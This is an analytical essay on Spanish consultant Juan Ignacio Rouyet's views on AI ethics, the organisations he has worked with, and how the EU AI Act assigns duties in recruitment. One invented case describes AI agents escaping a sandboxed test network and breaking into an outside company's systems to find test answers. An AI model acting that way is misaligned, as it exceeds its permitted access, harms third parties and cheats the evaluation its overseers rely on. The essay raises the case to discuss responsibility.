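# Juan Ignacio Rouyet on the ethical governance of artificial intelligence

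## Rouyet's career and the organisations he has worked with

Juan Ignacio Rouyet is a Spanish technology consultant, university lecturer and writer who argues for a humane use of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained as an engineer and holds a doctorate in computer science and telecommunications. In the early 2020s he worked for the consultancy Quint, taught at the online university UNIR and was president of We The Humans, a Spanish think tank on AI ethics.

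AI ethics is the study of how AI should be built and used, and of who answers for its effects. In an undated article on the risks of AI, the Ecuadorean newspaper El Comercio recalls one of the technology's best-known failures, an application that mistook a picture of two Black people for one of two apes. People chose the photographs the program learned from and decided it was ready for the public, though presumably nobody told it to insult anyone. A typical problem in AI ethics is what those people owed to the two in the picture.

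AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that an organisation or state uses to direct and control AI. For the photographs, it might have meant a rule requiring staff to test the program on people of every skin colour before release, and a named manager with the power to hold it back.

### A consultant's purpose

Philosophers, lawmakers and consultants all work on these matters, but with different aims. In *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, Misselhorn, a German philosopher and professor at Göttingen, holds that people may leave moral decisions to machines in some areas of life but not in others. She thinks that if anyone were to program machines to make life-and-death decisions, the state should define the algorithms, but that even the state should not be free to choose a principle that sacrifices innocent people. Her conclusion concerns what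 is permissible at all, and it applies to every such machine, whoever owns it.

In *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la ‘algocracia’*, Cecilia Danesi (2025) observes that algorithms now mediate much of people's daily dealings with one another. She wants a new social contract for the whole of society, based on digital rights, shared responsibility and transparent audits of algorithms. The EU AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, is an actual law of this general kind.

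A consultant, on the other hand, works for a single organisation that has often bought the software already and wants to know what its own staff should do with it. Suppose a company uses a program to sort job applications. A philosopher may ask whether a machine should judge people this way at all, and a legislator may fix what every such company owes to applicants. The consultant has to find out who in this company looks at the rejected applications, how often, and whether that person can overrule the program. Such advice can be far more detailed than a principle or a statute, but the client pays for it, and a consultant who recommends doing without the technology altogether may lose the contract. Nothing on record suggests that Rouyet has adjusted his advice for this reason, but the risk applies to any consultant's proposals, including his.

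Much of the recent debate concerns generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces text, images or other content on request. According to Telos (2025), the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, it can also produce video, music, computer code and molecules, and its results are original but not creative. The magazine also warns that if people let AI make too many decisions for them, their critical thinking, empathy, creativity and reading comprehension may atrophy.

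Rouyet has drawn much the same line between producing something new and being creative. In El Comercio, he gave the example of "The Next Rembrandt", a portrait that an AI system painted in Rembrandt's style after learning the patterns in his work. Rouyet said the system was not creative, because it painted what people told it to. His remark shows that he focuses on the person who gives the instruction. Because it concerns a program made to imitate one painter, it does not settle whether later, more general systems can be creative.

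### Engineer, manager and lecturer

Most of what is publicly known about Rouyet's career comes from two short promotional biographies, one from 2021 and one from 2023. They are good evidence of the posts he held at the time, but not of how well he did in them or of his earlier career.

The earlier biography, dated 20 April 2021, appeared on the blog of the Digital Enterprise Show, a technology trade fair. Rouyet (2021) mentions his doctorate first but plays it down, saying he considers himself "first and foremost a digital humanist". By this he seems to mean someone who wants technology kept to a human scale. He warns that if people do not think about what they want from technology, machines will do the thinking for them. He gives no year for the doctorate and names no earlier employer, so it is unclear how an engineer came to write about ethics.

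Rouyet lists his position that spring as Director of Delivery at Quint. In consultancies, "delivery" means carrying out the work clients have ordered, rather than selling it. A director of delivery is normally responsible for whether projects are finished to the agreed standard, which keeps the job close to the daily practice of organisations. Rouyet does not say which projects he oversaw or whether any involved AI, so the post does not prove that he has experience in governing AI systems.

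Rouyet directed a master's degree in technological entrepreneurship at the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja (UNIR). He also wrote for the magazine Digital Biz and was already president of We The Humans, where he was seeking what he called "a more human AI".

Two years later, in *Estupidez artificial*, a twelve-minute TEDx talk at Nebrija University, Rouyet (2023) turned from the ethics of machines to the ethics of the people who use them. The biography that the university published with the video lists the same organisations but omits two of his titles. According to the biography, he "helps customers get along with technology" at Quint and guides students towards sustainable and ethical entrepreneurship at UNIR, but it is unclear whether he was still Director of Delivery or director of the master's degree. His presidency of We The Humans is still listed. He also mentions a new outlet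 for his writing, esglobal, a Spanish publication on international affairs, alongside Digital Biz, and says he writes for them in his spare hours.

According to the two biographies, Rouyet was still combining consulting with work on ethics and teaching as of 2023. The later biography uses the word "ethical" in describing his teaching, while the earlier one gives only the name of the degree. That may reflect a change in what he taught, or only in how he described it.

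The newspaper El Comercio introduces Rouyet as president of We The Humans and as a lecturer at several universities, which it does not name. This supports his own account of the presidency and suggests that he taught at other universities besides UNIR. The article must be later than the first biography, because it calls Mark Zuckerberg's company Meta, a name the company took in October 2021.

The 2023 biography is the latest dated record of his posts. It is unconfirmed whether he still holds any of them at the end of 2026.

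### We The Humans

The think tank We The Humans promotes public debate about the use and proper development of AI, and helps organisations develop and adopt AI ethics. This account comes from *We The Humans*, a short description by aivancity, a French AI school that is the think tank's partner.

These are rather different activities. The debate is aimed at citizens, most of whom will never commission an AI system but live with the results of many. Supporting organisations is closer to consulting, since it means helping a company or public body turn a general commitment, such as fairness, into something its staff can act on. The combination suits a president who worked with clients and wrote columns in his spare time. However, the school gives no examples of organisations that We The Humans has helped, so it is hard to judge how far this support has gone.

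El Comercio calls the think tank We The Humans an independent ideas laboratory, but neither the newspaper nor the school explains who pays for it. This matters because We The Humans advises organisations on their ethics, and those organisations may also fund it.

Under their partnership, We The Humans and the school aivancity are to collaborate internationally to develop an AI "of trust and responsibility". The school mentions no joint course, research project or starting date, so the agreement is evidence of little more than that We The Humans had a foreign partner willing to be publicly associated with it.

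### OdiseIA

Like We The Humans, the Spanish Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence (OdiseIA) took up both public debate and advice to organisations. It began on 17 September 2019 with an event at the Google Campus. Its first board included Jesús Avezuela, director general of the Spanish foundation Fundación Pablo VI. The foundation described OdiseIA as the first observatory of its kind in Spain, and as an independent, non-profit association in which companies, universities, institutions and individuals could work together.

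The board drew its members from several professions. Idoia Salazar, a journalist and university teacher, was a founder and became president. Richard Benjamins led the responsible use of AI at the telecommunications company Telefónica. Asunción Gómez was a professor of computer science and AI, and Mónica Villas was an engineer who had worked at IBM. Mar Cabra was a journalist, and Ángel Gómez de Ágreda was a colonel with expertise in cybersecurity. Two senior government officials, one responsible for science policy and the other for digital affairs, attended the launch.

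Salazar explained the reasons for the new body in an essay for Fundación Pablo VI. She wrote that algorithms can analyse more data than any person and may reach better-founded conclusions from it, but for now they cannot put a decision in context or supply the ethics that would make it acceptable to society, so people must. In practice, this duty falls first on the engineer who designs the system, or on the engineer's team. They should supervise the data that go into it and check, either themselves or with other algorithms, for biases of race, sex or ideology that could harm someone. Salazar held that humans will make the final decision for as long as they want to. She thought the question to settle was whether people should let machines decide important matters alone, rather than whether machines would one day be able to.

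She also distrusted generalities, believing that each case and context brings its own considerations. She thought a good solution has to work for everyone involved, including the people affected by the algorithm's conclusions. The observatory's tasks are therefore to raise awareness, advise and educate.

OdiseIA wanted AI to succeed as well as to prevent harm. In the essay, Salazar expected that the public would welcome AI more warmly if it saw responsible use, and that talk of superior machines replacing people would delay the benefits. One can hold both aims in good faith, but they conflict when the responsible course is to leave a system unused. An observatory with an executive from a large telecommunications company on its board was bound to face doubts about which aim would come first.

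Funding was another difficulty. Punt TIC, a Catalan public network of digital centres, publicised a crowdfunding campaign for OdiseIA, which appealed to any person or organisation that wished to contribute to the ethical use of AI. Punt TIC explained that the contributions would allow OdiseIA to become an independent association. The foundation had already called it an independent association at the launch, so its independence may at first have been intended rather than real.

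OdiseIA presented its plans for 2020 at CEU San Pablo University. The observatory planned to advise companies, public bodies and universities, and to publicise good practice. At the time, according to Fundación Pablo VI, only one of the 35 companies in the Ibex, Spain's main share index, discussed ethics and AI in its annual report. Avezuela said at the event that the state "cannot give up regulating" technology, even though technology crosses borders, and that it should provide legal certainty so that technology serves the individual.

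The advisory work became more definite with a project called GuIA. In late November 2020, OdiseIA held an event with the Spanish government's office for digitalisation and AI and with IBM, Google, Microsoft and Telefónica to begin work on concrete measures for the responsible use of AI in Spain (Panorama Audiovisual, 2020). One result was *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética*, a guide to good practice that OdiseIA produced with the professional services firm PwC. It reviews 27 initiatives from around the world, matches ethical principles with the relevant legislation, and explains how an organisation can apply each principle, drawing on the methods of Google, Microsoft and IBM and on a case from Telefónica. Juan Manuel Belloto Gómez, the OdiseIA director in charge of GuIA, wrote the foreword. Like consultants' work generally, the guide is useful for its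 detail on procedure but limited by how much of that procedure comes from companies that sell AI.

All this is close to Rouyet's interests, but there is no confirmation that he belonged to OdiseIA. His name is not on the foundation's list of board members at the launch or its list of participants at the presentation for 2020. He does not mention the observatory in either of his biographies, although he mentions his magazine columns in them. These omissions make a prominent role before 2023 somewhat less likely. He may still have joined later or been an ordinary member, which would have attracted no notice in an association open to anyone. He has no known joining date or post there, and the GuIA guide is not evidence of what he would advise.

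## His argument about the people who use AI

Rouyet's argument about users grew out of a warning he wrote in a short biography for a trade fair, DES's *Juan Ignacio Rouyet* (2021), that if people do not think about what they want from technology, machines "will do it for us". His words literally predict that machines will form views about what people should want, which little ordinary office software did in 2021, but people can also leave such decisions to software that has no views. If an office installs a program that ranks its incoming e-mail and nobody decides which messages matter, the office ends up using the program's default ranking. Strictly speaking, the people who designed the ranking have then made the decision, and Rouyet's wording leaves them out. That is a weakness, because a company that profits from its default settings has good reason to want nobody to think about them.

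He gave El Comercio an example in which the company also plays a part. He said that an apparently harmless *navegador* (the Spanish word covers both web browsers and navigation devices) can reveal details of someone's personality, such as whether they go more often to bookshops or to bars. Few people who look up a street have decided that they want anyone to know this. They have failed to think about what they want from the technology, as he warned, but it would be harsh to call the resulting loss of privacy their fault. The remedy is personal care if the "we" in his warning means each user, but it could equally be a law if he means society.

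### The talk "Estupidez artificial"

The warning had become a claim about ethics by the time of his TEDx talk "Estupidez artificial" ("Artificial stupidity"), which Nebrija University lists under 2023. There is no known transcript, so the only guide to the argument is the unsigned two-sentence summary that the university published with the video. The summary's point is roughly that AI seems to be like us and we worry about whether it is ethical, but perhaps we should attend to how we can be ethical with it.

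The Spanish plays on two related verbs, *preocupar* (to worry) and *ocuparse* (to deal with something). Part of the complaint therefore seems to be that people can worry about the morals of machines for years without changing anything they do themselves.

Rouyet was probably not talking about treating AI systems well, though being ethical "with" AI could also mean that, as one might be honest with a colleague. According to the biography under the summary, he works for a technology that makes people "kinder, more joyful, more artistic", a goal that concerns only people. The title of the talk does not clarify much. El Comercio uses the same phrase for machines that repeat human mistakes, but that wording is the newspaper's own, and Rouyet may have meant the users' stupidity instead.

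His columns for Digital Biz and esglobal might have clarified this, but none has been found. No article of his on ChatGPT or generative AI has been found in another outlet either, so his opinion of the chatbots that were spreading at about the time of the talk is unknown.

### How much falls on the user

The summary could mean that users, as well as developers, have duties, which hardly anyone would dispute. Or it could mean that the ethics of AI depends more on how people use a system than on how it is designed. This is a much bolder claim, and if it were true, much of the effort that now goes into making AI systems safe and fair would be misdirected.

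The word "but" in the summary supports the bolder claim, since it contrasts our own conduct with the worry about the machine. However, the summary also includes a "perhaps", and advice about where to put one's effort doesn't imply a view about who is to blame. Someone can tell a friend to stop complaining about the weather forecast and buy an umbrella without thinking that the forecasters did a good job.

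The bolder claim would need a further premise, and an obvious candidate is that technology is neutral. Pedro Meseguer, a researcher at the AI institute of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), told El Comercio that AI can be neutral, like any other technology. If this were always true, the ethics of a system would depend entirely on how people used it. But the program that mistook two Black people for apes was faulty before any member of the public used it, and a user with the best intentions would have got the same insult. Meseguer did not leave everything to users either, since he wanted technology companies to have to comply with clear legislation on how applications handle the personal data they collect.

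In the article, Rouyet calls AI "very powerful" because it identifies patterns and learns, and he infers that its uses are unlimited and unsuspected. He does not call it neutral there. This is a better basis than neutrality for arguing that users are responsible. Developers cannot guard against uses they do not foresee, and the person who thinks of a new use may be the only one able to ask whom it could hurt. But a technology whose uses surprise its makers is likely to surprise its users too, and they generally know less about it.

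Some of his other remarks are about what companies build, for whom and at what price, and have little to do with users. He told El Comercio that the inequalities new technologies cause would keep growing. He wondered whether Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was thinking of bringing the "metaverse", a shared virtual world, to Sierra Leone, and whether Tesla also meant its humanoid robot, at about $20,000, for the Ethiopian market. Using the technology more carefully would not resolve this complaint, because the people he is worried about do not use it.

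Rouyet's remarks suggest he thinks users have duties too, but not that he thinks the ethics of AI depends mainly on how people use it. His comments on privacy and inequality are evidence against that reading.

### A rejected job applicant

An invented case may help show what users' duties involve. A manager at a hotel chain has 140 applications for one post as head cook. She pastes each CV into a chatbot and asks for a five-line summary. One applicant ran a kitchen of eight people for four years, which he mentions on the third page of his CV, but according to the summary he has never managed staff. The manager rejects him without reading the CV itself.

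She is at fault, because she made the decision and could have seen the evidence against it with one click. She does not need to know how a chatbot works to know that a summary leaves things out. She also cannot say that the chatbot turned him down, since it only produced five lines of text. Rouyet's 2021 warning fits her rather well. She never settled whether she wanted help finding the best cook or just fewer applications to read, so the chatbot's output determined which facts about his working life would count.

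Her employer may be at fault as well. Suppose the hotel chain has given her two hours to read the CVs, which would take four hours and forty minutes at two minutes each. It has also let her use the chatbot without any rule about checking the results, and it offers applicants no way to contest a rejection. These conditions partly excuse her but not the people who set the deadline, though she could still have told her superiors that the time was too short.

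How much the developer is at fault depends largely on what it knew and what it promised. An occasional slip by a general-purpose chatbot, sold with a plain warning to check its output, is a minor fault. It would be a serious one if the developer's own tests had shown that the chatbot often dropped material from the later pages of long documents, and the developer had still marketed it to recruiters.

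The case is different if every line of every summary is true but the chatbot regularly puts gaps in employment first. Applicants who took time off to raise children then look worse than they should. A manager who carefully compares each summary with the CV will find no error. The pattern is visible only across hundreds of applications, and the employer and the developer are far more likely than she is to examine so many together. Her duty to check, which was enough to save the cook, therefore gives these applicants almost no protection.

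The manager's carelessness does not reduce the developer's blame, because it does not make a defective product any less defective. Anyone who claims that the ethics of AI lies *mainly* in its use needs a way to weigh one party's faults against another's, and Rouyet does not offer one in his known remarks.

### Harm that nobody asked for

The manager asked for the summary, but AI systems sometimes do harm that the user neither requested nor foresaw. This is the main objection to relying heavily on users. El Comercio listed among the worries about AI that machines might become fully autonomous and disobey the functions their designers gave them, and added that literature and cinema had explored the idea.

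A second invented case makes the objection clearer. Suppose a laboratory wants to test how well its AI agents can find security flaws. These agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the laboratory sets them to work on a practice network that is meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents find a way out and break into an outside company's computers to look for the test answers. The laboratory's staff did not ask them to do this or foresee that they would.

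Rouyet said of the imitation Rembrandt that the AI painted what people told it to. That does not fit this case, because nobody told these agents to attack an outside company. His warning that machines will decide for us what we want from technology fits fairly literally, but not for the reason he gave. He thought this would happen if people failed to think about what they wanted, and people who design such tests have normally thought hard about that.

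He has not answered the objection in any known text. His best reply, inferred from his general position, is that use begins well before the first instruction. Somebody at the laboratory chose to run the test and to trust that the barriers around the agents would hold. People can be responsible for harm they did not foresee if they started something they knew they could not fully predict, much as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite he never ordered. Rouyet could add that he had already called the uses of AI unsuspected, and that failing to foresee a particular surprise is a poor excuse when surprises are to be expected.

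This reply is fair when the user is a laboratory with the staff and equipment to contain its agents. It is much weaker for the hotel manager, who cannot test what a system might do and can only decide whether to use it. The reply also depends on counting as users the people who try out a system before release, whom most of us would call developers. If "user" is defined that broadly, the ethics of AI does lie mainly in its use, but only because the word then covers almost everyone.

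## His proposals for organisations and the EU AI Act

Unlike the hotel manager, an organisation that buys AI can test a system first, set rules for its staff or turn the system down. Rouyet advises organisations for a living. Searches have found no publisher, date, extract or review for a book called *Inteligencia artificial con ética* ("Artificial intelligence with ethics"), which would be the natural place for his advice on these choices.

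The only book by Rouyet found so far is *Estupidez artificial*, which shares its title with his TEDx talk and has a subtitle meaning roughly "how to use AI without it using you". TELOS's *Que la IA no te excluya*, a notice about a discussion of AI and digital inclusion held on 29 May, probably in 2024, names him as the book's author and one of the speakers. The notice lists several ways in which AI could widen the gap between people with and without access to a technology. Its benefits may go only to those who can pay, and it may also spread disinformation, create security risks, work against diversity or cause addiction. According to TELOS, Rouyet calls all this "artificial stupidity", which occurs when we let AI act without taking responsibility for it.

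The stupidity in the title therefore seems to be mostly ours, which the summary of the talk left unclear. But the definition fits some items on the list better than others. It fits someone who forwards an invented news story, because that person has let AI act without taking responsibility. It fits someone who can't afford a subscription only if "we" includes the companies that set prices and the governments that could subsidise access. The other speakers, one of whom was a psychologist who treats behavioural addictions, may also have influenced the list.

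The notice also mentions his blog, "Los robots no harán yoga" ("Robots will not do yoga"), which takes a humanist view of technology. No other book of his has been found.

### What he leaves to the organisation

Rouyet's ideas give a company some values to start from in governing its AI. He wants technology to make people kinder and more artistic, and he worries about unequal access. He also told El Comercio that software that infers personal habits directly affects a person's freedom and privacy. These values can conflict, and he does not say which should take priority. For example, a training program that adapts to each employee may help slower learners most, but only by recording in detail how everybody works.

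He also does not say who should decide. "Our responsibility" could fall on the board, the head of personnel or the recruiter, and companies tend to neglect duties that everyone shares. His known remarks include no procedure for assessing a use of AI before adoption or monitoring it afterwards, and no rule about who is accountable for harm.

As far as the public record shows, he offers organisations an attitude to adopt but not a system of governance. He may well have worked out governance procedures for clients or through We The Humans without publishing them, as consultants rarely publish the advice they sell.

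Other Spanish bodies have described the procedure in detail. A guide from the ISMS Forum, an information security association, covers ethical strategy, ethical risks, organisational governance, the life cycle of models and data, staff training, and compliance with the EU AI Act. Since 2024, the Act has settled some of the matters that Rouyet leaves open.

### What the Act requires of a company that uses AI

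Article 5 bans the practices that the Act places at the top of its scale of risk. They include manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified treatment, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

The next category is high-risk systems, whose use can seriously affect safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists areas in which a system normally counts as high-risk, including recruitment, where it covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A system in a listed area can be exempt from this classification if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by format, but never if it profiles people.

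For these systems, the Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. Their main duties for recruitment software are as follows.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trains and tests the system on relevant, sufficiently representative data | Makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
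| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand and override it | Gives the oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
| Information | Writes instructions covering purpose, accuracy and known risks | Follows the instructions, and tells the people it assesses that it is using the system |
| Records | Builds in automatic logs and keeps technical documentation | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
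| Problems | Corrects, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Suspends use if it sees a serious risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |

Under Article 25, a deployer can unintentionally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The hotel chain whose manager fed CVs to a general-purpose chatbot could meet the last condition, and would then have far more legal obligations than it had planned for.

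Two further duties are not limited to high-risk systems. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about AI for the work they do with it. Article 50, on transparency, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, sound or video.

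The bans and the literacy duty have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties in recruitment were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed replacing the companies' literacy duty with a task for the Commission and national governments to encourage such training. A company therefore needs to check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording or dates.

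The Act contains little on compensation. *¿Regular Para Innovar?* (Suarez Puga, 2026) reports that the Commission has dropped its proposal for a separate directive on civil liability for AI, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for losing the chance of a job. A rejected applicant has to rely on data protection law, equality law or the ordinary civil courts.

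### His comment on the regulation

The only comment found from Rouyet on the EU AI Act concerns a draft. He told El Comercio that the Commission was proposing a framework with four levels of risk, from "minimal" to "unacceptable". He said the top level covered uses that would be completely forbidden, such as a government using the technology to know a citizen better.

The draft must be the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The article mentions a price Elon Musk gave for Tesla's robot in September 2022, so Rouyet probably spoke between then and the Act's adoption in 2024.

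His example is broader than the ban. The proposal would have stopped public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness based on their social behaviour or personality if the score led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. A tax office that used AI to spot undeclared income would know some citizens better without breaking that rule. The newspaper paraphrases him, so the imprecise wording may not be his. A reader who took the example literally would expect much more protection against the state than the Commission had offered.

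The example also mentions only governments, which was accurate in 2021, but the adopted Act extends the ban on social scoring to private companies. That change matters for Rouyet's audience. No comment by him has been found on the final text or on the duties of deployers, the part of the Act closest to his interest in how people use AI.

### An illustration: software that ranks applicants

Companies commonly buy programs that score job applicants. Suppose a ceramics company in Castellón buys one that gives scores from 0 to 100, then receives 400 applications for a dispatch planner job. The recruiter reads the 40 with the highest scores, and the other 360 applicants get a rejection e-mail.

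The program evaluates candidates by profiling them, so it is a high-risk system and the company is its deployer. Once the high-risk duties apply, the company must use the program according to its instructions and have someone oversee it who is able and allowed to overrule it. The company must also keep the logs, watch for problems and tell all 400 applicants that it is using the system. Any applicant seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear explanation of the program's role and the main reasons for the outcome. If the package can also infer emotions from video interviews, the company should leave that function switched off, because the Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to recruitment.

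The Spanish Workers' Statute also entitles the works council to know the parameters and rules behind any algorithm that affects access to employment. The EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another firm relies heavily on it. The case of the 360 unread applications looks similar, so the company would be safer if a person had a real part in rejecting them.

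The ethical questions begin with how many rejected applications a person should read. The Act requires competent oversight but does not set a number. The recruiter could read 30 of the 360, chosen at random, which would take two hours at four minutes each. If one in ten of the rejected applicants deserved an interview, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in fifty did, the chance would fall to about 45%. The company has to decide how high a rate of wrongful rejections it is willing to miss, and two hours is little time to spend checking for the higher of these rates.

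An accurate score may still be unfair. Suppose the program has learned that people who live more than an hour from the factory tend to resign sooner, and gives them lower scores. This counts against people who can't afford to live nearby, including some who would gladly have moved for the job. Spanish equality law protects people from discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic situation, so a rejected applicant might have a case. But the company can ask whether the practice is fair before anyone sues, and it can tell the supplier to leave distance out.

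The manufacturer can also ask whether it needs the program at all. The Act requires public bodies and a few kinds of private firm, such as banks that assess people's credit, to study the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. An ordinary manufacturer that is hiring staff has no such duty. It may still do the study, but the Act does not require it to read 400 applications by hand if the results are bad.

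Rouyet's idea of artificial stupidity describes the unread 360 rather well, because the company let the program act and nobody took responsibility for the result. The idea is less helpful to a recruiter who wants to know whether 30 is enough, or to a director deciding whether distance should count.

### Who in the company decides

Esade, a Spanish business school, and IBM give a definite answer to the question that Rouyet leaves most open. Esade Center for Corporate Governance wrote the *Guía de Consejeros para una IA ética* (2025), a guide for company directors, with IBM's consultants. In an article that refers to the guide, Esade argues that AI now affects strategy, risk, the organisation of work and, increasingly, whether society accepts the company as legitimate, so boards can no longer treat it as a merely technical, operational matter. They must govern systems that learn, decide and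 act with varying autonomy, while the technology and the rules are both uncertain.

Rouyet would probably not object to this, but the emphasis is different. A board can refuse a purchase, pay for the recruiter's two extra hours and dismiss a manager who ignores the rules. But it meets only occasionally and is unlikely to notice that a program is marking down people with long commutes. The recruiter might notice, and Rouyet's appeal to the people who use AI also applies to her. A company needs both, and some way for her to tell the directors what she notices.

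IBM sells AI, so the guide shares the limitation of OdiseIA's GuIA, and directors should look elsewhere for the argument against buying.

### Ethics without enforcement

Companies can easily fake voluntary ethics. The ceramics company could publish principles that include "human oversight" and still leave 360 applications unread. An applicant would see the principles and the polite e-mail, but could not compare them with what the recruiter did. The transparent audits that Danesi wants would help.

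This objection applies more to Rouyet than to most, because his known remarks contain no test that a company could fail. Almost any firm can claim to want a more human AI, but a deployer that breaks its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

The Act, though, leaves each country to name the authorities that impose fines and to set the detailed rules on penalties. Spain's bill on the good use and governance of AI went to a parliamentary committee for its report only on 8 June 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados in *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

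The usual reply is that law is not enough. IESE Business School calls a legal framework a fundamental milestone but insists that regulation is not the only means of securing ethical AI. It argues that rules and standards also need decision-makers with clear values and moral competence, including both the people who design and introduce a system and those who use it. This is close to Rouyet's position, and the Castellón example supports it, because a company there could meet every legal duty and still make bad choices about the sample, the commute and the purchase itself.

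The reply shows that companies need ethics beyond the law, but not that a voluntary commitment will supply it. A commitment is worth more when outsiders can catch the company breaking it, and a sincere company can arrange that with little effort. For example, it could promise to read 30 rejected applications for every post, record how many of those applicants it then invited to an interview, and give the works council the figures each year.
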